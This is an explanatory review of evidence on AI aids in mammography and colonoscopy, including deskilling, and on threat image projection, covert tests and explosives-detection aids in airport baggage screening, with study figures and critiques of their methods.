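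More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS. After adjustment, radiologists using AI found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, while the increase in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant. The alerts led to 61 diagnoses of DCIS, or 0.23 per 1,000, so they cannot explain most of the rise in DCIS. Perhaps radiologists became more suspicious of any mammogram without a "normal" label, as they would if they were responding to the higher prevalence of cancer among those mammograms.

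### Cancers behind a "normal" label

A "normal" label makes it explicit that the aid has found nothing, so it could encourage the kind of reliance that made readers miss unmarked cancers in earlier studies. In the AI group, the software classed the mammograms of 154,891 women as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these cases to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer.

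At the detection rate of the group without AI, they would have found about 36. The shortfall is only weak evidence that the label made them overlook some cancers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 15. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious in a "normal" mammogram might also have switched viewers before reporting it, which would have counted the cancer in the other group. Radiologists using AI also recalled slightly more of these women, so the label does not seem to have made them less willing to recall women.

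Radiologists spent less time on mammograms the AI had labelled, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a label nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the usual viewers, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the label and how much from easier images. The study has not yet reported interval cancers, so its figures exclude cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

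Since radiologists found so few cancers in "normal" mammograms, a programme might stop reading them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the AI group's "normal" mammograms had gone unread, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as before.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study in which mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 7 received a normal result without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that detection rose by 15%, but the recall rate rose by nearly as much. Radiologists who see only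 the riskiest third of mammograms face about three times the usual prevalence. Both the higher prevalence and the AI's marks should make them more willing to recall patients.

### Before and after AI in Denmark and the United States

Many PRAIM radiologists worked both with and without AI during the same months, so any effect of AI on their habits could have influenced their readings in both groups. Comparing a programme before and after it adopts AI avoids this problem, although other things may also change between the two periods.

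In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A change in criterion alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so either the readings became more accurate or the women screened were different. Radiologists also did a third less reading, which may have contributed to the drop in false positives because each additional reader can raise a false alarm.

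*National deployment of AI-driven workflow has equitable impact in breast cancer screening* reports the results of ASSURE, an American study that compared 208,891 examinations read with AI with 370,692 from the period before it. A second radiologist reviewed the examinations that the AI rated high-risk. Cancer detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. That is one more cancer for every five additional recalls, compared with one for every 23 recalls before AI. The extra human review may account for much of the gain, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the AI's marks. The lead author works for the developer, DeepHealth, as Allegretto notes in *AI-driven workflow delivers equitable breast cancer care*.

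Among six studies compared in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the change in recall rate ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. The review attributes this variation to where each programme sets its triage threshold and how it settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

### Unaided detection after exposure to AI

An aid could also affect how people examine cases without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can develop into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. Adenomas are not rare, since doctors find at least one in roughly a quarter of patients. The share of examinations in which doctors find at least one is called the adenoma detection rate.

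*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

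| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the loss was among less advanced growths. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma, so it is more plausible that they searched less carefully.

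If using AI makes people worse at detection without it, trials in which the same people work with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. After AI was introduced, it appears to have raised detection from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it, but detection was 28.4% before anyone had used it. The same concern applies to PRAIM and to MASAI, where the same radiologists read for both groups.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The records did not include inspection times, so the researchers could not check whether doctors were hurrying. Detection on days with AI was also lower than before its introduction. That difference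 was not statistically significant, but it would be expected if the new patients had fewer adenomas or the heavier workload affected every examination.

The decline also varied across doctors and centres. The five women among the doctors did about a quarter of the unaided examinations, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Rates also fell more at centres where they were initially high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

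In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when AI reliably handles one part of the job, doctors may move their attention to other parts. They considered this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. They recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate monitoring of aided and unaided performance. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses for rigorous trials to test.

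Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
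| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times those before AI (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But these doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase. The measure also ignores the smallest polyps.

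Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be real but temporary. Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is closer to the Polish situation because only half the examination rooms at their centre had AI. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without it did not decline. However, doctors may improve with practice over such a long period, which could offset some harm from the AI.

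Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on radiologists who read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study of medical AI, the Polish one. A test in breast screening would have to be far larger because targets are much rarer. Researchers would need nearly 60,000 mammograms read without AI before its introduction, and as many read without it afterwards, to reliably detect a one-fifth drop from six cancers found per 1,000 women.

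## Threat image projection: artificial threats in real baggage screening

Because almost no passenger carries a bomb, many airports use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds X-ray images of threats to the images of passengers' bags while screeners are working.

The idea behind threat image projection (TIP) is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to suggestions about radar monitors and industrial inspectors that Broadbent discussed in 1964. Cormier and Fobes (1996) wrote a *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, an explosives-detection machine, for the American aviation authorities. Many countries now require airports to use TIP.

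### How TIP works

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of TIP records from cabin baggage screening at a European airport. The airport had two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 threat images. Each library showed roughly 250 guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items from four angles each. For 2.9% of passengers' bags, the software picked a threat image at random and added it at a random position in the bag's X-ray image. Airports generally use a rate between 1% and 4%.

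A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted an artificial threat. If it had, the screener inspects the X-ray image again with the artificial item removed, since the bag could still contain a real one. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. A screener who does not respond to an artificial threat in time sees a message that they missed it. The system logs each artificial threat as a hit or a miss under the screener's login.

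*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another version for checked baggage. Many checked-baggage screeners work out of sight of the passengers, so the software can show them a complete image of a bag that isn't there. Checkpoint screeners can see the real bags, so the software can add only the threat to a real bag's image.

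The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses TIP to monitor how well screeners identify prohibited items, to keep screeners attentive, and to maintain their skill with items they do not routinely see, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). TIP also makes threats less rare, which should counteract the prevalence effect.

These purposes can conflict. Training often depends on repetition, but an image makes a poor test once screeners have learned to recognise it. Test quality matters to screeners as well as passengers, because TSA and the European Union require extra training for low scorers. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores.

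### A hit rate without a false-alarm rate

TIP gives a hit rate for cabin baggage but no usable false-alarm rate. The system counts a screener's alarms on bags without an artificial threat, but Hofer and Schwaninger point out that some of those alarms are correct because the bag contains a real prohibited item. Buser and colleagues add that many others are for large bottles of liquid or electronics that passengers should have taken out of their bags.

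Without a false-alarm rate, an airport can't separate skill from willingness to raise an alarm. Suppose two screeners each have a d′ of 2.5, but one stops 2% of harmless bags and the other stops 15%. By the formula given earlier, the first would detect 67% of threats and the second 93%. Real screeners differ about this much. Among 333 cabin screeners in Hofer and Schwaninger's study, the alarm rate for bags without an artificial threat ranged from 0% to 19%. An airport that rewards high TIP scores may therefore be rewarding screeners for stopping more bags.

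The version for checked baggage can avoid this problem by including harmless artificial bags. These made up half the images in Hofer and Schwaninger's checked-baggage study, so the researchers could calculate a real false-alarm rate for each screener.

The missing false-alarm rate also makes it harder to use TIP records to study fatigue. Meuter and Lacherez used such records to examine workload and shift length in *When and why threats go undetected* (2016). A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, reports that performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. EU rules allow 20 minutes of continuous screening, according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Fatigue could explain the decline, but screeners facing a long queue might also choose to stop fewer bags. Either would lower the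 hit rate, and only a false-alarm rate could help tell them apart.

### How many images a fair score needs

A TIP score also depends on luck, since some screeners happen to get easier images than others. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variation is real and 30% is chance. Researchers can estimate reliability by dividing each screener's images into two sets and correlating the two hit rates. If a score has reliability *r*, a score from *k* times as many images has a reliability of

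*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Hofer and Schwaninger correlated screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. For cabin screeners, seven months of data gave a correlation of only 0.33. Each set contained half the images, so the full seven months would have a reliability of about 0.5 by the Spearman–Brown formula with *k* = 2. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, one month of data gave a correlation of 0.70, and six months gave more than 0.9.

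The cabin images were so easy that nearly all screeners scored close to the maximum, so their scores differed little. The checked-baggage images were harder, and researchers had prepared each one in advance. The cabin software put threats at random positions in whichever bags were being screened, so the difficulty of its images varied much more.

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million responses collected from 728 cabin screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They found that the formula accurately predicted how reliability increased with the number of images. The table shows how many images each screener needed in the first and last six months of the study, and how many screeners saw too few.

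| Reliability | Images needed, first six months | Screeners with too few | Images needed, last six months | Screeners with too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 16% | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 25% | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 52% | 728 | 100% |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. By the end of the study, a screener's score needed 324 images to reach a reliability of 0.8, which meant inspecting about 11,000 bags.

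The number of images needed rose because the average hit rate rose, leaving less difference between screeners. Screeners may have become better at detecting threats or learned to recognise the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of the library each year, so many images could have stayed in use for years. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

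TSA requires airport managers to check TIP scores every month and to retrain anyone below a target. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study saw an average of 345 images in six months, about 58 a month. At that rate, a screener who detects 80% of threats in the long run would score between about 70% and 90% in most months because of chance alone. If American screeners see a similar number, managers who rely on monthly scores will retrain some competent screeners and miss some who need retraining.

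### Flawed images and real threats

A TIP score can be reliable without measuring how well a screener identifies threats. Buser and colleagues report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners considered about a third of an airport's cabin TIP images unrealistic. A screener who notices that part of an image looks artificial can score a hit without identifying the threat.

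TSA may replace images that nearly everyone detects and review those that many screeners miss, in case they are unrealistically difficult. But screeners may miss an image because the real item is also hard to see, and removing that image would raise scores without improving security.

Buser and colleagues examined whether TIP scores reflect the detection of real items by comparing the scores with the results of covert tests, in which someone tries to take a prohibited item through the checkpoint. In 1,184 tests with the item in a cabin bag, screeners detected 79% of the items, a lower rate than for TIP images. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation above average was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of detecting the item, which corresponds to a rise from 79% to about 85%.

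TIP scores therefore contain some information about real detection, but skill may not explain the whole link. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a screener who stops more bags will do better on both. The researchers also averaged TIP results from the six months before and after each covert test, so they did not strictly test whether TIP scores predict later performance. The airport discussed the result with the screener after each test, which could have affected some of the later TIP scores.

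Other evidence is mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and others that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert-test results in one dataset and no correlation in another. CASRA (2012) reports that people who do better on a separate X-ray object recognition test also get higher TIP scores. This supports the idea that TIP partly measures visual skill, but the object recognition test also uses artificial images.

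TIP scores are more useful for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real threats they miss. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to detect 90% of real threats.

### Covert tests in the United States

TSA told GAO that it runs about 6,500 covert tests a year, in which role players try to take prohibited items through checkpoints or put them in checked baggage. The results are classified, and GAO omitted them from its 2016 report, along with TIP scores. The public version of a later report (GAO, 2017) also omits covert-test results.

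The Washington Free Beacon's *Johnson Touts Improvements at TSA, But Problems Persist* says that Department of Homeland Security staff took mock explosives and weapons through checkpoints at dozens of American airports, and that screeners missed them in more than 95% of cases. The department's Inspector General had reported the results in 2015. Further tests by the Inspector General found deficiencies in 2017, according to *Aviation Security*, GAO's 2019 report on covert testing.

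GAO notes that the 2015 tests challenged the whole security system, including its equipment and procedures, so the 95% figure is not the share of threats that screeners miss in X-ray images. An item can get through because a machine, a pat-down or a hand search fails, and TIP measures none of these. Investigators looking for weaknesses may also choose harder tests than software that picks images at random would. For the same reasons, the result is not comparable with the 79% detection rate at the European airport, where Buser and colleagues included only tests of bag screening.

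Covert tests can also make screeners look better than they are. In 2015, TSA hired a contractor to repeat its standard covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in earlier tests by local TSA staff. TSA suspected that some of the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted struggled to find role players the screeners would not recognise. The gap later narrowed, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports about the contractor's findings.

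A TIP score and a covert-test result can differ even if both are accurate. To score a TIP hit, a screener only has to press a button, but in a covert test staff may also have to find the item when they open the bag. Screeners also get far more practice with TIP images, some of which have visible flaws. Covert tests show more realistically whether a threat would get through, but few airports could run enough of them to score each screener. In Buser and colleagues' study, screeners averaged only 2.5 covert tests each, compared with more than 1,000 TIP images.

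### Gaps in the American TIP records

GAO found that TSA did not have a detailed national record of performance, even though TIP collects data automatically. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP results, and others may have reported only some of theirs. All the airports in the two highest risk categories reported results in 2014, but reporting by smaller airports had generally become worse.

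Some airports had TIP switched off for long periods because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. Older machines could not send their results automatically, and staff did not always upload them by hand. TSA did not regularly check for missing data. A few airports had legitimate reasons for the gaps, such as operating only part of the year, but TSA could not say how many.

GAO considered the TIP data too incomplete to describe national trends. TSA used the data to revise the image library but did not analyse them nationally to see where screeners needed more training. It regarded TIP mainly as a tool for local managers, and officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used it to decide who needed training. GAO recommended that TSA collect complete results and analyse them nationally. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and planned a system to identify airports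 with missing data.

### Whether TIP improves detection

No controlled study appears to have shown that TIP makes screeners better at detecting real threats. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists familiarity with threats, motivation and vigilance among the benefits. These are plausible, but QinetiQ has supported Britain's TIP programme for more than 20 years and has a commercial interest in the system.

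The most direct evidence is a study by Catchpole and colleagues that Becker and colleagues cite. Detection rates rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not, and screeners said TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopted TIP may also have had better training or management, so this comparison cannot establish that TIP caused the difference.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, but their conditions differ from those of real screening. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the scattered extra targets raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. TIP raises the prevalence of serious threats from almost zero to about 3%. The relative increase is large, but 3% is well within the range where Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed many targets. TIP may therefore reduce the prevalence effect without coming close to removing it.

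The benefit also depends on which threats the library contains. Extra targets of one kind did not help Becker and colleagues' volunteers find another kind, but the volunteers did improve slightly at finding a target that appeared in only a fifth of the extra trials. The extra targets need not be identical to the real ones. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiment, the burst of frequent weapons helped people find different guns and knives. A varied library should therefore help more than one dominated by a single type of threat, although nobody seems to have tested this with working screeners.

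TIP sends no message when a screener clears a bag without an artificial threat, so it avoids much of the repeated "no target" feedback that Caruso and colleagues linked to a stricter criterion. It does tell screeners when they miss an artificial threat, which could matter because a target that people never notice cannot make targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues' volunteers missed about 30% of the extra targets when they received no feedback.

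However, screeners may learn that the threats they find are never real. Suppose a screener detects 90% of artificial threats and raises an alarm on 5% of other bags. At the European airport's insertion rate, 1,000 bags would produce about 26 alarms for artificial threats and 49 for other bags, hardly any of which would contain a bomb. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may come to assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it did not insert an artificial threat. They recommend frequent covert tests partly because these make screeners expect real threats.

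An aviation authority could test TIP by switching it on at randomly chosen checkpoints and off at others, then comparing covert-test results between the two groups. If screeners without TIP found 79% of test items, about 950 covert tests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 84%. The study would need more tests if results varied widely between checkpoints. TSA already runs several times as many each year, though not all of them test X-ray screening. The periods when some American airports had TIP switched off might have allowed a rough comparison, but TSA's covert-test results from those years were unreliable too.

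### Computed tomography

Most evidence on TIP comes from machines that produce flat X-ray images. Buser and colleagues studied machines with one or two views and excluded data from the newer systems that the airport was testing. Airports are now installing computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce three-dimensional images that screeners can rotate.

On a CT scanner, an artificial threat has to look right from every angle and fit among the objects around it, so flaws may be easier to notice. Screeners can also rotate the image, which could make the threats easier to identify. If this raised hit rates close to 100%, airports would need even more images to distinguish one screener from another. CASRA lists a 2025 study of virtual-reality training for CT screening among its publications, but there seems to be no published study of how well TIP measures or improves detection on CT scanners.

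## Automated aids in baggage screening

The extra detail in a CT image can help software as well as screeners. Many airports use software that checks each bag for explosives, and manufacturers now also sell programs that recognise guns, knives and other prohibited items.

### How the machines find threats

Software detects explosives mainly by their material. The X-ray machine measures how strongly each part of a bag absorbs X-rays of different energies, and the software uses this to estimate the type of material. It marks any region whose properties resemble those of an explosive. To detect guns and knives, which are recognized mainly by shape, developers train a neural network on X-ray images, much as they do with mammograms. CASRA describes material-based detection as standard for checked baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage, while shape-based recognition is just becoming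 available.

Objects overlap in a two-dimensional image, so the software often has to analyze a mixture of materials. A CT scanner combines views from many angles, so the software can measure each object separately, which should reduce false marks. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), two-dimensional machines that meet the European C2 standard detect 80–90% of explosives but mark about 20% of harmless bags. Some newer software marks fewer than 10% of harmless bags, and CT may bring the figure below 5%, although that estimate comes from airports and manufacturers.

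An airport can use the machine's result in two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the machine draws a red frame around the suspicious area, and the screener decides whether to clear the bag or send it to secondary search. In automated decision, every marked bag goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks.

### Which mistakes put people off an aid

In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson studied how people react when an aid gets an easy case wrong. In their first experiment, the aid missed either easy targets or difficult ones. People who saw it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, where they most needed help, so they performed worse overall. In a second experiment, misses and false alarms on easy cases were similarly harmful.

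Software that identifies objects by their material may mark something any screener can see is harmless and still be better than the screener at detecting explosives. Obvious mistakes are a better guide to a human colleague's ability, because someone who overlooks an obvious gun will probably overlook a partly hidden one too.

People may also respond differently to false alarms and misses, perhaps because false alarms are usually easier to notice and so make an aid seem less accurate. Rice and McCarley tested this explanation in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011). Young adults searched simulated baggage X-rays with an aid that gave its verdicts as text messages, and a second message after each image showed whether their answer was right. This made the aid's misses as noticeable as its false alarms, but people still used the false-alarm-prone aid less than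 the miss-prone one and performed worse with it. The difference shrank in a second experiment, in which false alarms were presented as neutral messages instead of explicit misjudgements.

The effect has not appeared consistently. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used another simulated baggage task, with points awarded to encourage people to be cautious, lenient or neutral. They found that the aid's misses and false alarms generally did not differ in how they affected accuracy or speed. People did report targets faster with the miss-prone aid, which is reasonable because a mark from a strict aid is stronger evidence. The thesis on simulated baggage screening described earlier also found that false alarms did no more harm than misses.

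Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports three experiments in which people searched coloured X-ray images for a knife, helped by an aid that was right 93% of the time and gave its verdict as text. People made poor use of the aid despite its accuracy. Their performance best matched the least efficient of the models compared, in which a person sometimes just defers to the aid.

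A mark that shows a location may be more useful than a verdict on the whole bag. In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, Liechty (2019) had people search for a knife in bags shown for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. They searched without help, with an aid that indicated a location, or with one that gave a verdict of "stop" or "pass". When the aids were 90% reliable, both helped people tell bags with knives from those without, and the location aid helped more. The benefit disappeared at 60% reliability.

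These experiments used volunteers. Working screeners can recognise many threats on their own, so an aid can help them less with those items than with others.

### Where screeners need help

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested professional screeners at two international airports. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without an aid, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year's experience detected both much better with the aid.

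This difference arises because a complete bomb has several components that screeners learn to recognise in training, while explosive material alone lacks the other components and has no distinctive shape. Software that measures material can therefore provide information that the screener lacks. For a complete bomb or a gun, it more often confirms what a trained screener has already seen. The screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with automated aids, so experience may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

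In the same experiments, automated decision led to better detection than on-screen alarm resolution or no aid, with slightly more false alarms. Hättenschwiler and colleagues considered the increase acceptable for airports.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, examined the aid's accuracy more closely with 122 professional screeners. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives in simulated cabin bags, each shown from two angles. Three simulated aids marked possible explosives. One resembled the two-dimensional machines then in use, another had a stricter cut-off, and the third worked like the first but was switched on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's newsletter gives these figures:

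| Simulated aid | Explosives marked | Other bags marked | Marks that were correct | Marks that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Strict cut-off | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The first two aids distinguished explosives from other items equally well (each had a d′ of about 1.9) and differed only in their cut-off. Both greatly improved detection of bare explosives. But screeners found 79–88% of complete bombs whichever aid they had, even the one that marked only 21% of them. To reach 79% with that aid, they must have found at least 73% of the bombs it left unmarked, so a missing mark did not stop them from recognising a familiar threat.

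### Correct marks that screeners dismissed

Screeners ignored about half the correct marks on bare explosives when they used the aid with the ordinary cut-off. Huegli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to dismiss the true ones. The screeners would have detected more of these explosives by sending every marked bag to secondary search.

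The table's evidence for a cry-wolf effect is that screeners dismissed so many correct marks while accepting some false ones. Screeners also acted on marks about as often as the marks were correct, but this match is not itself evidence of a mistake, because a perfect screener would produce it too. If 30% of marks were correct, a screener who accepted every correct mark and rejected every false one would act on exactly 30% of them.

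The screeners accepted correct marks more often than false ones, so they were not dismissing marks at random. They also cleared most of the false marks, so the final false-alarm rate was similar with all three aids and only slightly higher than without one. Clearing false marks is the main advantage of on-screen resolution, but the method works only if the screener can recognise the explosive. When a mark falls on something the screener cannot identify, it may be based on better evidence than the screener's decision to overrule it.

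A stricter cut-off could therefore lower screeners' detection by less than it lowers the aid's own hit rate. If an aid marks 86% of bare explosives and screeners accept half of those correct marks, they find 43% of the explosives through the aid. They would find about the same share with an aid that marks 60% if they accepted 72% of its correct marks.

The aids' marks were probably correct more often in the experiment than they would be at a checkpoint. The shares of correct marks imply that about 9% of the experiment's images contained explosives. CASRA estimates that artificial threats and covert tests put simulated explosives in only 1–2% of the images that screeners see at work. At that prevalence, only 4–8% of the ordinary aid's marks would be correct, and 11–20% of the strict aid's. Screeners at a checkpoint may therefore have even more reason to dismiss marks.

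### Threats without a mark

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger analysed data from 98 professional screeners who judged 384 images each. Of these images, 48 (12.5%) contained a gun, knife or bomb, including 16 (4.2%) with a bomb. One group judged easier images without an aid, a second judged easier images with an aid, and a third judged more difficult images with the same aid. The aid marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless bags.

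| | Aid, easier images | Aid, harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False marks dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| Unmarked harmless bags stopped | 9% | 3% |

On the easier images, screeners found more bombs with the aid than without it. Even so, both aided groups found fewer than the software had marked.

The experiment by Huegli and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the aid. Nobody searched the harder images without an aid, so many screeners might have missed the same bombs anyway. Each condition also had only four unmarked bombs, which may have been unusually hard to see.

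Signal detection theory gives another reason for doubt. By the formulas given earlier, screeners in both aided groups had a d′ of about 1 on unmarked bags. Their criterion was stricter for unmarked bags than for marked ones by 0.3 on the easier images and 0.65 on the harder ones. With an aid this accurate, an ideal user with a d′ of 1 would shift their criterion by more than 3. These estimates are rough because some of the false alarms were for suspected guns or knives, but even if the screeners' true d′ for bombs was 2, the ideal shift would be about 1.7. The screeners seem to have given the aid too little weight, as volunteers did in the experiments with coloured dots. The high miss rate for unmarked bombs is still dangerous, but urging screeners to trust the aid less would probably not fix it.

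An explosives aid can also draw attention away from a gun or knife. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searching grey images for knives missed most of them when the aid had marked something else in the bag. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested whether this happens to professionals when the mark is for a different kind of threat. They analysed data from 99 screeners, who each judged 534 images, of which 12% contained a bomb, 6% a gun and 6% a knife. The aid correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs for everyone, but its 32 wrong marks differed between three groups:

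- all on harmless bags;
- all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag;
- half on each kind.

Screeners in the two groups with misplaced marks had a miss rate for knives about eight percentage points higher than screeners whose wrong marks all fell on harmless bags. Screeners had to click on the weapon to score a hit, so stopping a bag because of the wrong object did not count. The effect was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise.

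The second group's result is striking because every marked bag contained a threat of some kind. A screener who had worked this out could have stopped every marked bag without a false alarm. At an airport, most marks fall on harmless bags, so a screener has less reason to keep searching after rejecting a mark.

The third group did no better than the second at finding knives, even though only a quarter of its knives were in a bag with a misplaced mark, compared with half of the second group's. Huegli and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable mixture of errors is harder to deal with. But the third group also missed more guns than the first, so it may have contained some weaker screeners.

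All three groups detected 90–93% of the bombs, although the aid marked only 75%. They must therefore have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones, many more than the screeners in the 2022 study found. The bombs were easier to recognise, and they were almost three times as common, which would have made screeners more willing to report them.

### Searching every marked bag

Because screeners dismiss so many correct marks, both Hättenschwiler's and Huegli's teams recommend considering automated decision, or telling screeners to send every marked bag to secondary search. Screeners would still examine the images, because an explosives aid is not designed to find guns and knives and misses some bombs.

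The results of the 2022 experiment allow a rough calculation of what this would achieve, assuming that screeners would treat unmarked bags exactly as they did then.

| Sent to secondary search | Bombs | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| Easier images, screener may clear marks | 54% | 9% |
| Easier images, every marked bag searched | 85% | 18% |
| Harder images, screener may clear marks | 39% | 4% |
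| Harder images, every marked bag searched | 80% | 13% |

The change would send many more bombs to secondary search, but it would also add about 90 searches for every 1,000 harmless bags. An aid that marked 5% of harmless bags instead of 10% would halve that number. CASRA cites computer simulations in which airports could, without more staff, search 5% of bags because of the aid's marks, whereas searching 20% would be impractical. The aid in the 2022 experiment falls between these figures, so the case for automated decision depends partly on airports buying machines that make fewer false marks.

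CASRA suggests clearly instructing screeners to send on every marked bag when fewer than half of an aid's marks are correct. In practice, this condition would apply to almost any aid. If 2% of bags contain simulated explosives, an aid that marks 90% of those bags must mark fewer than 2% of the others for most of its marks to be correct.

These experiments tested only decisions about X-ray images, but a secondary search can also fail. The officer doing that search would see many harmless bags in a row and would know that a machine had selected most of them.

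### Approval and use at airports

European regulations set minimum hit rates and maximum false-alarm rates for explosives detection, and airports with C2 machines may relax some rules on what passengers must unpack. In 2018, Hättenschwiler and colleagues reported that most countries had not yet widely introduced explosives detection for cabin baggage. By 2021, according to CASRA, airports in most countries that used it sent marked bags directly to secondary search. Huegli and colleagues reported in 2025 that some countries still let screeners clear the marks, because a false-mark rate of up to 20% can slow a checkpoint. In the United States, TSA has been replacing two-dimensional checkpoint machines with CT scanners that run explosives-detection software.

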